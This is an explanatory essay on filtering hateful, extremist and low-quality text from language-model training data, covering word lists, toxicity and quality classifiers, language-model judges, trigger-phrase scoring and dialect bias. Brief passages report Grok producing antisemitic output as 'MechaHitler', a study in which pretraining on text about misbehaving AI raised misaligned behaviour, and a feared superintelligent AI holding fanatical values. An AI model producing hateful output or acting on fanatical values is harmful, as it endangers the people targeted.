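# Filtering toxic and extremist text from AI training data, and what it does to a model's values

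## How training text shapes a model, and why filtering it involves values

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and it underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, most of it copied from the web. Training-data filtering means removing some of that writing before the model learns from it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons to filter, including making the model more capable, lowering costs, keeping test questions out of the training data, and making the model less biased and abusive. The last of these has started a political argument, because somebody has to decide which writing is hateful or extreme, and software then applies that decision to billions of pages.

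### From the web to a chatbot

Building a training set begins with a crawl, in which software follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, which has collected pages this way since 2008, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was adding three to five billion new ones every month. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) explain in *Language Models* that even the part of this that ends up in a training set is too large for anyone to read, so developers use automated tools to sort it.

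The next step, cleaning, removes formatting code and other debris from within each page. Filtering then keeps or drops whole documents. Mixing sets how often the remaining documents appear, since a developer may want the model to train on an encyclopedia three times and a discussion board once.

Albalak and colleagues divide every filter into a utility function, which gives each document a score, and a selection mechanism, which uses the score to decide whether to keep the document. For example, a filter might estimate the probability that a document comes from Wikipedia and keep everything above 0.9. A computer can apply that rule to the whole web without further help, but a person chose Wikipedia as the standard and set the threshold at 0.9 rather than 0.7. Filters for toxicity, extremism and quality can all work this way. Some criteria, such as whether a page is in Portuguese, leave little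 room for taste, but Albalak and colleagues concede that "high-quality" can be quite ambiguous. Serrano and colleagues say the right choice depends on whom the model is meant to serve, since one community may want a model built without erotica, offensive material or misinformation, and another may not.

The text left after filtering is used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of learning. The model reads a passage and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next word, computes a penalty (the loss), and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody needs to label the text, because it already contains the correct next word.

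To predict text well, a model has to learn more than grammar. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence that stops just before the year. Any year would be fluent, but a model will favour 1776 only if it has learned some history.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. An introductory essay, *LLMs roleplay characters*, compares this with finishing someone else's half-written text about a meeting, which a person can do well only by working out who is writing and why. A base model makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with five more, as if continuing an exam paper. In post-training, developers make it useful by training it on example answers, having people rate competing replies, and adjusting the model towards the kind that raters prefer. Some also train it to follow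 a written set of principles, a method called Constitutional AI. Many finished systems add a guardrail, a separate model that checks prompts and answers while the system is in use. A guardrail can block a reply, but it doesn't change the model that wrote it.

### How a view in the text becomes a probability

Take the unfinished sentence "The family that moved in next door is …" and imagine a corpus in which it occurs 100 times. In 60 of them the next word is "friendly", in 30 it is "quiet", and in 10 it is "dangerous". (The numbers are invented.) The usual loss for each occurrence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. Averaged over the hundred, that comes to

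L = −(0.60 ln p₁ + 0.30 ln p₂ + 0.10 ln p₃)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the model's probabilities for "friendly", "quiet" and "dangerous". A model that spreads its bets evenly scores about 1.10. A model that puts 90% on "friendly" and splits the remainder does worse, at 1.26, because the penalty is heavy on the forty occasions when some other word follows. The lowest score available is 0.90, and a model reaches it only when its probabilities equal the frequencies in the text: 60%, 30% and 10%. Training pushes towards that point. Nobody has to tell the model that one newcomer in ten is a menace.

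A filter run over the corpus would remove nine of the ten documents with "dangerous", as intended. It would also wrongly remove six of the "friendly" ones because they contain swear words, and these are called false positives.

| Next word | Documents before | Probability before | Documents after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 60 | 60% | 54 | 63.5% |
| quiet | 30 | 30% | 30 | 35.3% |
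| dangerous | 10 | 10% | 1 | 1.2% |

The chance of a hostile continuation has dropped from one in ten to one in 85. Removing all ten documents would not have reduced it to zero because, as Serrano and colleagues point out, language models in practice give every word in the vocabulary a nonzero probability.

In a real corpus, the same sentence seldom occurs a hundred times, so a model pools what it has learned from similar sentences about neighbours, newcomers, foreigners and the suburbs. Its predictions also depend on all the preceding text. If the sentence appears in a local newspaper's welcome column, "dangerous" becomes very unlikely, but under the letterhead of a party that campaigns against immigrants, it may well be the most likely word. A base model can therefore express many different views of the neighbours, depending on the kind of author it is continuing. A filter that deletes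 the party's website should mostly affect continuations in that party's voice, and only experiments can show how far the change extends to ordinary conversation.

Unfiltered web text is not a neutral sample of what people think, because a corpus counts documents, and people who post all day count for more than people who never post. Some sentences labeled dangerous may also come from a history of a pogrom, in which the author quotes the mob to condemn it.

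### What a model knows, what it can recognise, what it is inclined to do

The history book shows why it helps to distinguish three things that filtering might affect: a model's knowledge, recognition and disposition. The Khmer Rouge, the movement that ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, had a slogan that Angkar, the ruling organisation, could not make mistakes. A model has knowledge of the slogan if it can report who used it and what happened under their rule. It has recognition if it can see the similarity in a leaflet from a new movement that says its leader is never wrong, even if the leaflet contains no name or phrase from the older case. Disposition is what the model tends to say or do, such as whether it recommends an infallible party when asked how a country should be run. Some papers call this "propensity". All three terms describe the model's output and imply nothing about whether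 it has an inner life.

Researchers test a model's knowledge with quizzes, its recognition with sorting tasks, and its disposition with open-ended requests that it could answer in different ways. Knowledge doesn't imply disposition, since a good historian of the Khmer Rouge knows its doctrine well without being inclined to follow it. Filtering, though, removes whole documents, and a single document can supply facts, examples of extremist language and a tone to imitate. Deleting it may therefore affect knowledge, recognition and disposition, but a measured drop in one is not evidence of a drop in another. After filtering, a model may produce fewer insults while knowing just as much about fascism, or it could lose facts about fascism and still be ready to express admiration for a strongman.

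*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a long essay posted on the online forum LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same difficulty about *Mein Kampf*. A model that never encountered such ideas in pretraining would understand less about how they arise and spread, even though excluding the book looks like an obvious precaution. The essay favors a model that is aware of the horrors of human history and has values that help it see why books like Hitler's are so misguided. It also gives the opinion, without testing it, that filtering works poorly in practice.

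There is good experimental evidence that the balance of a pretraining corpus can affect a model's behaviour even after post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on corpora with differing amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Increasing the share of synthetic documents about misbehaving AI led to notably more misaligned behaviour, while increasing the share about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not erase them. However, the experiment concerned the conduct of AI systems, not political or religious doctrine, and the drop to 9% came from adding text, whereas filtering removes it.

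### Why fanaticism in particular

A fanatical ideology is a doctrine that its followers hold with absolute certainty, refuse to correct, and use to justify severe harm to outsiders. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines it similarly, as dogmatic certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and readiness to use any means. The most dangerous form combines high levels of all three. A Nazi who stayed open to evidence might change his mind, and Martin Luther King Jr. had strong convictions but rejected violence and sought allies across racial lines. Neither definition mentions rudeness. A theologian can politely defend eternal torture for unbelievers, and a football fan can swear at a referee without holding any fanatical belief. This distinction matters because most experiments on filtering have measured rude or hateful output, or risky knowledge, rather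 than fanaticism. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced extreme antisemitism and called itself "MechaHitler". The output was clearly hateful, but it does not establish that the system held a doctrine and would have resisted correction.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* bases its case partly on history, counting fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the Mongols needed no such ideology to build an empire and that imbalance of power is the better explanation, but blamed ideology for Stalin's Great Purge.

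Writers on suffering risks, or s-risks, have a larger fear about the future. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines these as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, distinguishes suffering that arises as a by-product or in nature from suffering that somebody wants to cause, and traces the deliberate kind to sadism, tribal hatred and the wish for vengeance. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* warns that fanatics may even think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", who can include everyone who does not share their creed. Until now such people have needed a state to do harm on a great scale. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that a superintelligent AI might remove that limit, either by obeying a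 fanatical owner or by having fanatical values of its own. It also reports a survey in six countries. Among the 1,084 respondents kept, 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, gave consistent answers in favour of creating a hell for evil people if none existed. The paper acknowledges that online samples' replies to abstract hypotheticals are weak evidence of what people would do. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), of the Center on Long-Term Risk, expect in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that preventing malicious personas from emerging in AI models would probably reduce s-risks. All of this is speculative. Baumann calls his scenarios informed guesses. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, considers outcomes worse than human extinction very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself, but adds that so few people study the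 question that it is hard to know.

### Two claims about filtering

Anyone who takes that fear seriously has a reason to keep fanatical text out of the training data. Supporters of filtering claim that it protects a model from fanatical ideologies, while critics claim that it locks the designers' current political boundaries into the model.

The rival claim rests on an old suspicion in social theory. Commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* at the Effective Altruism Forum, a doctoral student in sociology argued that danger also comes from confident worldviews that pass as neutral and rational, including liberal and technocratic ones, and cited Western support for the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66. A co-author of the essay replied that fanatical anti-communism largely drove that support, and that liberal democracies can correct themselves through a free press, courts and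 elections. The reply has some force for governments, but it is less clear what would correct a filter. Albalak and colleagues observe that knowledge of effective data selection has become concentrated in a few organisations, many of which do not share their methods, so outsiders often cannot inspect the filtering choices they might want to dispute. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* itself acknowledges that filtering could let developers censor whatever they disagree with.

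The two claims can both be true, since a filter might remove genocidal tracts along with the pamphlets of a land-reform movement that its designers found alarming. They can also both be false, if the filter misses fanaticism written in polite prose and post-training sets the model's politics regardless of what the filter removed.

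## What toxicity, extremism and quality filters actually measure

Both claims assume that a filter can find the text its designers want to remove. No program can measure hatred or fanaticism directly, so designers use measurable features that they hope indicate it, such as swear words, web addresses, or similarity to comments that people rated as rude.

### Three targets and five documents

Researchers on online abuse use "toxicity" largely to mean bad manners. The best-known toxicity classifier, Perspective API, comes from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive others out of the conversation.

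A text is extremist because of what it advocates, whatever its tone. It argues that some group should lose its rights, or that violence against the group is justified. Fanaticism is narrower because it also depends on how someone holds a belief, which a single web page may not reveal.

Quality is even vaguer. Developers usually call a text high-quality if it resembles an encyclopedia article, a published book or a good lesson, but it can still be wrong or cruel.

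Five invented documents show how far apart these targets lie:

1. A courteous essay, with footnotes, argues that the state should take citizenship away from a minority.
2. A history page quotes radio broadcasts that called for a genocide.
3. A former extremist describes what he used to believe, in the words he used at the time.
4. A gay man greets his friends online with a reclaimed slur, an old insult that the people it was aimed at now use among themselves.
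5. A football fan swears at a referee.

A perfect extremism filter would remove only the essay. A perfect toxicity filter would remove the football fan's post and keep the essay, which is never rude. A quality filter would probably remove the greeting and the football post because neither looks much like an encyclopedia.

### Word lists and banned sites

A blocklist is the simplest filter. The makers of C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl, used a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene and Otherwise Bad Words". They removed every page that contained a listed word, whether the page was pornography or sex education.

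Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran two word lists over English pages that Common Crawl collected in August 2024 to see which words cause the most removals. The five most common matches for C4's list included "sex", "porn" and "nude", so it works mainly as a pornography filter. The list from Hatebase, a database of hate speech, matched most often on "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". Filtering on "slave" removes abolitionist writing along with defences of slavery, and it is unclear why "married to" is on the list.

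Word lists also miss a lot of toxic text. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, point out that a hateful page passes the filter if its author avoids the listed words. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) gives a rough measure of how much lists miss. A word list found toxic language in only 0.01% of C4's documents, as expected in a dataset already filtered for listed words, but a classifier found it in 5.75%. The classifier's figure is probably too high, because one toxic sentence was enough to count a whole document as toxic.

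Developers can also exclude whole sites by address. The Falcon team semi-automatically built a list of addresses to block for its RefinedWeb corpus. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that address lists may work well against pornography but do not deal directly with other offensive text. Nearly every page of a pornographic site is pornographic, but blocking a blogging platform because it hosts a racist essay could also remove a large number of harmless pages. Some developers instead list the sites they want to include. For the BLOOM model, volunteers at hackathons chose websites to crawl.

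### Classifiers trained on rated comments

A toxicity classifier replaces the list with a statistical estimate. The designers collect comments, ask people to label the toxic ones, and train a model to predict the labels. The model learns which words and phrases tend to appear in comments labeled toxic, and can then score new text between 0 and 1. A developer might discard everything that scores above 0.7.

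Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, became the standard tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 29 that used it to filter pretraining data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They also found that Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude or unreasonable *and* likely to drive people away, but its labelling instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. Perspective receives only the text, with no information about who is speaking to whom. A 2022 study that Hartmann and colleagues cite found that it detects antisemitism only at a very basic level, which is a serious weakness if a developer hopes to use it to filter extremist text.

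Jigsaw also retrained its toxicity classifier without publishing version numbers. When other researchers used a later version to rescore a standard set of test prompts, unchanged, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A developer who filtered the same text a few years apart, with the same tool and threshold, could therefore end up with noticeably different corpora.

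Designers built these classifiers for comments, but developers also apply them to web pages, which are usually longer. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters it received, roughly eighty words, so a developer who submitted a whole page got a score for only its opening. Developers can instead split a page into pieces and use the highest score, but then longer pages have more chances to fail. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless piece in a hundred and its errors are independent, a harmless page of fifty pieces has about a 39% chance of removal (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

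Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of Perspective. Perspective's idea of toxicity will last longer, because Jigsaw also released labelled comments that others have used to train their own filters. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a classifier trained on 320,000 of these comments with the stated aim of matching Perspective's performance.

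A filter's name is a poor guide to what it detects, which can depend heavily on how its training labels are handled. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), describes a "hate" detector trained on Jigsaw comments with the tags "toxic", "severe toxic", "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "identity hate". Comments with no tag, or only the tag "obscene", were used as examples of acceptable text, and all others as examples of hate. A comment tagged as an insult because it calls someone an idiot therefore counts as hate. The training labels are public, so anyone can check them.

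Different toxicity classifiers flag different sentences. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, Perspective flagged 459 sentences at a threshold of 0.8, an open tool called Profanity Check flagged 2,155, and the Dolma classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity Check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

### What a small error rate does to a large corpus

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000,000 documents, and the developer wants to remove 10,000 of them, or 1%. A filter catches 90% of these targets, which is 9,000, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990,000, which is 19,800. It removes 28,800 documents in total, and only 31% of them are targets. Harmless documents outnumber targets by 99 to one, so even a 2% error rate removes more harmless documents than targets.

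A filter's recall is the share of targets it catches (90% here), and its precision is the share of removed documents that are targets (31% here). Moving the threshold trades one for the other. The middle row below shows the filter just described, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Targets caught | Others wrongly flagged | Targets removed | Others removed | Precision | Targets left in |
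|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the highest scores | 60% | 0.2% | 6,000 | 1,980 | 75% | 4,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% | 1,000 |
| Anything suspicious | 98% | 10% | 9,800 | 99,000 | 9% | 200 |

Going from the middle threshold to the bottom one catches another 800 targets and deletes another 79,200 harmless documents, or 99 for each target. Which setting to use depends on whether the developer thinks a few hundred genocidal tracts can do real damage. If so, they have a reason to choose the bottom row. Otherwise, they will choose the top.

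The developer may also reply that losing 2% of the harmless text matters little because the web has so much of it. That is a fair reply if the filter's mistakes are random, but a much weaker one if the filter keeps removing text by the same kinds of writer.

Precision falls as the target becomes rarer. If targets made up 0.2% of the corpus, the middle filter would remove 1,800 of them along with 19,960 other documents, a precision of 8%. Rarity also changes what a score means. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that collection, the odds would be 7 to 3. In a corpus where one text in a hundred is toxic, Bayes's rule would multiply those odds by 1/99, and the chance would fall to about 2%. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers often used thresholds such as 0.7 without stating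 or justifying them.

### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier works like a toxicity classifier, but it learns from examples of text the developer wants to keep. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one on samples of Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. OpenAI then discarded web pages that the classifier scored as too different from these samples. If a developer used textbooks or school lessons as the reference instead, the classifier would give higher scores to pages that look educational.

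Stranisci and Hardmeier rebuilt two classifiers of this type, one with Wikipedia as its standard and one with OpenWebText. They trained each one to distinguish 50,000 reference documents from 50,000 random web pages. The random pages served as examples of low quality only because they were ordinary, and nobody had judged them to be bad.

The results undermine the idea that a quality filter also removes harmful text. The Wikipedia version removed about 15% of all sentences but kept at least 90% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. (Stranisci and Hardmeier give both 90.5% and 93.5%.) The OpenWebText version removed 45% of all sentences and kept 69.3% of the flagged ones. Random deletion at the same rates would have kept about 85% and 55% of the flagged sentences, so they survived both quality filters more often than sentences in general did. The comparison depends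 on how accurately the word lists and classifiers flagged sentences, and it covers only text that mentions identifiable people.

Quality filters also remove far more text than word lists and toxicity classifiers do. Depending on the group of people mentioned, C4's word list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions in these samples, the Hatebase list and the three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1%, and the quality filters removed between 11% and 45%. Quality filters may therefore do the most to determine whose writing a model learns from, even though their moral purpose is the least obvious and the political argument about filtering concentrates on toxicity and extremism.

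### Language models as judges

None of the filters described so far can reliably distinguish a page that promotes hatred from one that reports it. A newer approach gives a language model the whole page and written instructions for classifying it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) wrote such instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o, including examples and a request to reason step by step. A page is labelled "toxic" if it has harmful intent, "topical" if it discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, and "safe" if it does not involve a harmful subject. A recruitment page for a terrorist group would be toxic, and a newspaper's investigation of that group would be topical.

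The judge was applied to a million pages each from Common Crawl and two cleaned extracts of it, C4 and FineWeb. Of the scheme's five categories of harm, "Hate & Violence" and "Ideological Harm" come closest to extremism.

| Corpus | Verdict | Hate & Violence | Ideological Harm | Sexual content | All five categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | toxic | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Common Crawl | topical | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 3.4% |
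| C4 | toxic | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| C4 | topical | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | toxic | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| FineWeb | topical | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 10.6% |

For every page that promotes hatred or violence, the judge found about six pages in Common Crawl that discuss it, nine in C4 and twelve in FineWeb. A filter that removes pages by subject will therefore delete mostly journalism, history and criticism. The table also shows that C4, which was built with older filters, has much less sexual material than raw Common Crawl, but its share of hateful pages is no lower and its share of ideological harm is higher. This is probably because quality filters remove many shopping pages, so news, health and politics make up more of what remains.

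These percentages are based on the judge's labels, which are sometimes wrong. On a test set of 491 pages labelled by two human experts, the judge had a recall of 79% and a precision of 87%, compared with 51% and 80% for Perspective. For Hate & Violence alone, the judge's recall was 61% and its precision 73%. Mendu and colleagues attribute this weaker result to pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them. The test set also contained a far higher share of toxic pages than the web does. When the true share is something like 0.2%, even a low false-positive rate could wrongly flag as many pages as are actually toxic, as in the earlier example.

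The prompt did not work as well with other judges. Google's Gemini 2 Flash caught 55% of the toxic pages, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 caught 3%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may well do better, but a developer would have to test the model and the prompt together. Running a large model over a whole corpus is also expensive, so Mendu and colleagues used the judge's labels to train a small classifier called HarmFormer. It caught only 44% of the Hate & Violence pages that the judge had identified, and many of its false alarms were again pages reporting hatred. The team has not yet trained a language model on a corpus filtered this way, so the benefit of keeping topical pages is still a reasonable guess.

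"Ideological Harm" is also too broad a category to single out extremism. It covers political radicalisation, false health claims and pseudoscience, and its example of a toxic page is a Reddit thread where someone asks, with an obscenity, why conservatives are the way they are. In a related experiment, the judge labelled as toxic a passage that accused microwave manufacturers of having no interest in their product's effects on health.

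### Scoring a document by what might follow it

In 2021, Ngo and colleagues at the AI company Cohere judged documents by the probability a language model gave to a hostile slogan coming next. If the probability was high, they reasoned, the document probably expressed a similar view.

They first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on unfiltered web text, so that it would know what hateful writing looks like. They then wrote "trigger phrases", short statements of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as "Social justice warriors hate the white race." For each document they took an excerpt from the beginning, added a trigger phrase, and had the model compute how likely the phrase was at that point:

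log p(t | d) = Σ log p(wᵢ | d, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here d is the excerpt, t is the phrase, and w₁, w₂ and so on are its words. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives each word, given everything before it. A score closer to zero means that the phrase is less surprising, so the slogan scores higher after a rant about race than after a recipe for lentil soup. Ngo and colleagues removed a document if its score for any phrase exceeded −4.0, which cut the corpus by 3.7%.

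Eleven colleagues then read samples without relying on the scores. They judged 9.43% of the documents marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.66% of those marked to stay, so harmful text was fourteen times as common in the documents the method marked for removal. But they judged 83.16% of the documents marked for removal to be harmless. Another 5.86% explained or argued against hateful views, compared with 0.80% of the documents marked to stay. People who write against racism use much of the same vocabulary as racists, so the slogan can be a plausible continuation of either kind of writing.

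The four phrases and many of the texts they removed were political. The other three phrases were "Black people are inferior to white people", "Antifa is anti-American" and a complaint that illegal immigrants take working-class jobs. Only the one about Black people is plainly a statement of racial supremacy. Filtering with the Antifa phrase alone removed a conservative group's description of itself, a report on Donald Trump's remarks about German car exports, a joke comparing religious morality to food from the trash, and a newspaper's rules asking readers to be civil in their comments.

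Models trained on the filtered text produced less toxic output, as measured by Perspective. Their average worst score was 0.78 with all four phrases, 0.88 with a blocklist alone and 0.93 with no filter. The immigration phrase alone lowered the score to 0.77, while the phrase about racial inferiority lowered it to 0.83. This may be because angry arguments about immigration contain a lot of abuse, which would make the phrase a good detector of abuse whether or not it detects extremism. Ngo and colleagues see an advantage in letting developers choose phrases that suit different values, but they warn that a malicious user could write phrases that remove the speech of political opponents.

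### The five documents again

The table below shows each filter's expected verdict on the five invented documents. These verdicts are predictions based on how the filters work, not test results.

| Filter | Courteous essay | History page | Ex-extremist | Reclaimed slur | Football fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | keep | could go either way | probably remove | remove | remove |
| Banned sites | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep |
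| Toxicity classifier | keep | could go either way | probably remove | probably remove | remove |
| Quality classifier | keep | keep | could go either way | remove | remove |
| Language-model judge | probably remove | probably keep | probably keep | keep | keep |
| Trigger phrase | remove, if a phrase fits | could go either way | could go either way | keep | keep |

The essay, the only document that advocates anything terrible, gets past the first four filters. It has no listed words, and its host is an ordinary website. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, which a reader can recognise only with background knowledge. The essay's footnotes should get it past a quality classifier. The trigger-phrase method would catch it if a researcher had thought of that minority in advance, but even that might not be enough, because Ngo and colleagues found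 that their phrases about politics worked better than their phrases about sexism or homophobia. The language-model judge has the best general chance and would probably catch the essay, though its recall for Hate & Violence is 61%.

The position of the quotation matters for the history page. A toxicity classifier that scores only the opening will keep a page with a sober introduction, but one that scores every piece and takes the maximum may remove the page for a single quoted sentence. The former extremist's text is more likely to be removed because he quotes himself. "I believed they were vermin" differs from "they are vermin" only in the words "I believed" and the past tense, and a classifier trained on short comments is unlikely to have learned to give those differences much weight.

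The last two posts fail because of the words they use. Hartmann and colleagues found repeated evidence that Perspective flags reclaimed slurs too often. They also quote the documentation of Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, which says that swearing raises the score "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". The football fan's post is arguably toxic by Jigsaw's definition, so a toxicity filter should remove it, even though it isn't extremist.

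Albalak and colleagues note that developers often run several filters in sequence, and a document has to pass all of them. A developer who combined the word list, the toxicity classifier and the quality classifier would most likely remove the greeting and the football post and keep the essay, and might also remove the former extremist's account.

### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 papers, nearly all of them technical reports on English-language models, to see which strategies developers describe. The figures below come from counting the models in their table, and some models appear in more than one row.

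| Strategy | Models |
|---|---|
| Trusted sources only, such as Wikipedia and books | 7 |
| Pages chosen by a rule, such as Reddit upvotes | 5 |
| Quality classifier | 5 |
| Toxicity classifier | 4 |
| The developer's own safety policy | 4 |
| Word lists and similar rules | 3 |
| People who choose or check the data | 3 |
| Banned sites | 1 |
| No strategy mentioned | 10 |

No row in the table is specifically a filter for extremism. The largest group is the ten of 37 models whose reports mention no strategy, including GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The newest models in the table date from 2024, so the survey doesn't cover how much developers have disclosed about models from 2025 and 2026.

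Stranisci and Hardmeier see developers becoming less open about their filtering over the years they cover. The makers of C4 released both filtered and unfiltered versions of the corpus, so others could study what the filter had removed. In its later report on the Gemma models, Google says little more than that it filters "to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances", using rules and classifiers it does not specify. The Dolma and RefinedWeb teams are exceptions to this trend. Some developers also detect toxic text without deleting it. Meta did this for Llama 3 and used the results in a later stage of development.

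A developer may have filtered its training data even if its report mentions no filter. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

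## Whose text is removed: dialects, minorities and unprestigious writing

Researchers have repeatedly found that filters' mistakes are spread unevenly across people's writing. If they were spread evenly, a filter that wrongly removed 2% of harmless text would do little damage. Some studies measure the removal of text by a group, such as forum posts in a dialect, and others measure the removal of text about a group, such as news reports on transgender athletes. The second kind doesn't show how much of a group's own writing is removed, because a page about gay men may be a memoir, a sermon against them or an advertisement for pornography.

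### The 2021 audit of C4

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without its word list, which had removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%). They considered it impractical and ethically doubtful to identify who wrote each document, so they estimated the document's dialect instead. A program gave each document a probability of belonging to each of four varieties of English, and they assigned it to the most likely one.

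| Variety of English | Share removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

African American English is a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. "Hispanic-aligned" and "White-aligned" are looser labels for wording that resembles tweets from places where many Hispanic or white people live.

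The word list explains only part of why C4 has so little African American English. Of the 365 million documents left after filtering, about 256,000, or 0.07%, were in this variety. If those were the 58% that the list kept, there were about 441,000 before filtering, or 0.11% of the 395 million. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, later counted them directly and found 447,032, also 0.11%. Without the word list, African American English would still have made up only about one document in 900.

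Most of the scarcity therefore arose earlier. C4's other rules had already cut 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million. They dropped any line without closing punctuation, any page with fewer than five sentences, and any page that a language detector was less than 99% sure was English. Each of these rules could easily hit informal writing, but Dodge and colleagues did not measure dialects in the uncleaned pages, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed and how much the crawl simply never found. The crawl was certainly lopsided in other ways. India, with one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, hosted 3.4% as many of C4's pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many. (Many websites use foreign hosts, so these figures understate how much Indians and Nigerians wrote.)

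### How reliable is the dialect detector?

The 42% figure depends on a program that is often wrong. Its designers trained it on 60 million tweets and census data on race and ethnicity in the places the tweets came from, and web pages are not much like tweets. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English, all with some training in linguistics, to read documents that the program had classified as being in that dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents that the program had given a 50% to 60% probability of being in it, but in only 23% of those it had given more than 90%. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms or of musicians such as Lil Wayne, and at least one was a document in Hawaiian Creole.

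The word list removed 42% of a mixture that included conversation, rap lyrics and spam. Deas and colleagues found that almost 15% of these documents shared a run of at least eight tokens with a hip-hop lyric before the list was applied, and 12% did afterwards. Lyrics and spam probably contain more listed words than everyday conversation does, and if so, the list removed less than 42% of everyday African American English. It is still believable that the list removes the dialect at a higher rate than other text, because some listed words are common in the dialect and much rarer outside it.

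Because of the same errors, 0.07% may overestimate how much survived. Among the C4 texts that did contain features of the dialect, the three readers thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to have a human author, and others came from companies imitating Black speech on social media ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). The program presumably also misses some genuine examples, which would lower the estimate.

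### Why filters misread dialects and identities

C4's word list was first made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Blocking too much does very little harm there, since the user can just type the rest of the word, but in a training corpus the same caution deletes whole documents. The list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues point out that people find it less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, but a word list can't take the speaker into account.

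Toxicity classifiers learn from people's ratings, so what they filter depends on who the raters are. If raters hear hostility in a dialect, the classifier will treat ordinary features of that dialect as signs of toxicity, even in text without slurs. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) is the standard reference for this problem. A 2021 follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes*, examined who the raters are. According to *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), the follow-up found that Perspective's scores match the attitudes of conservative white women among the raters, who tended to perceive African American dialects as more toxic.

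Words that name a group can cause a similar error. If most of the rated comments containing "gay" are insults, a classifier may learn to count the word itself as evidence of toxicity, and it will give a wedding announcement a higher toxicity score for containing it.

### Sixteen newer filters

Developers have added many kinds of filter since C4. Deas and colleagues tested sixteen, including language detectors, the Dolma toxicity classifier, quality classifiers with various reference texts, and language models instructed to rate quality. They ran the filters on web documents that the dialect program had classed, with at least 80% probability, as African American or White-aligned English. Thirteen gave the African American English documents worse average scores than the White-aligned ones, which makes their removal more likely.

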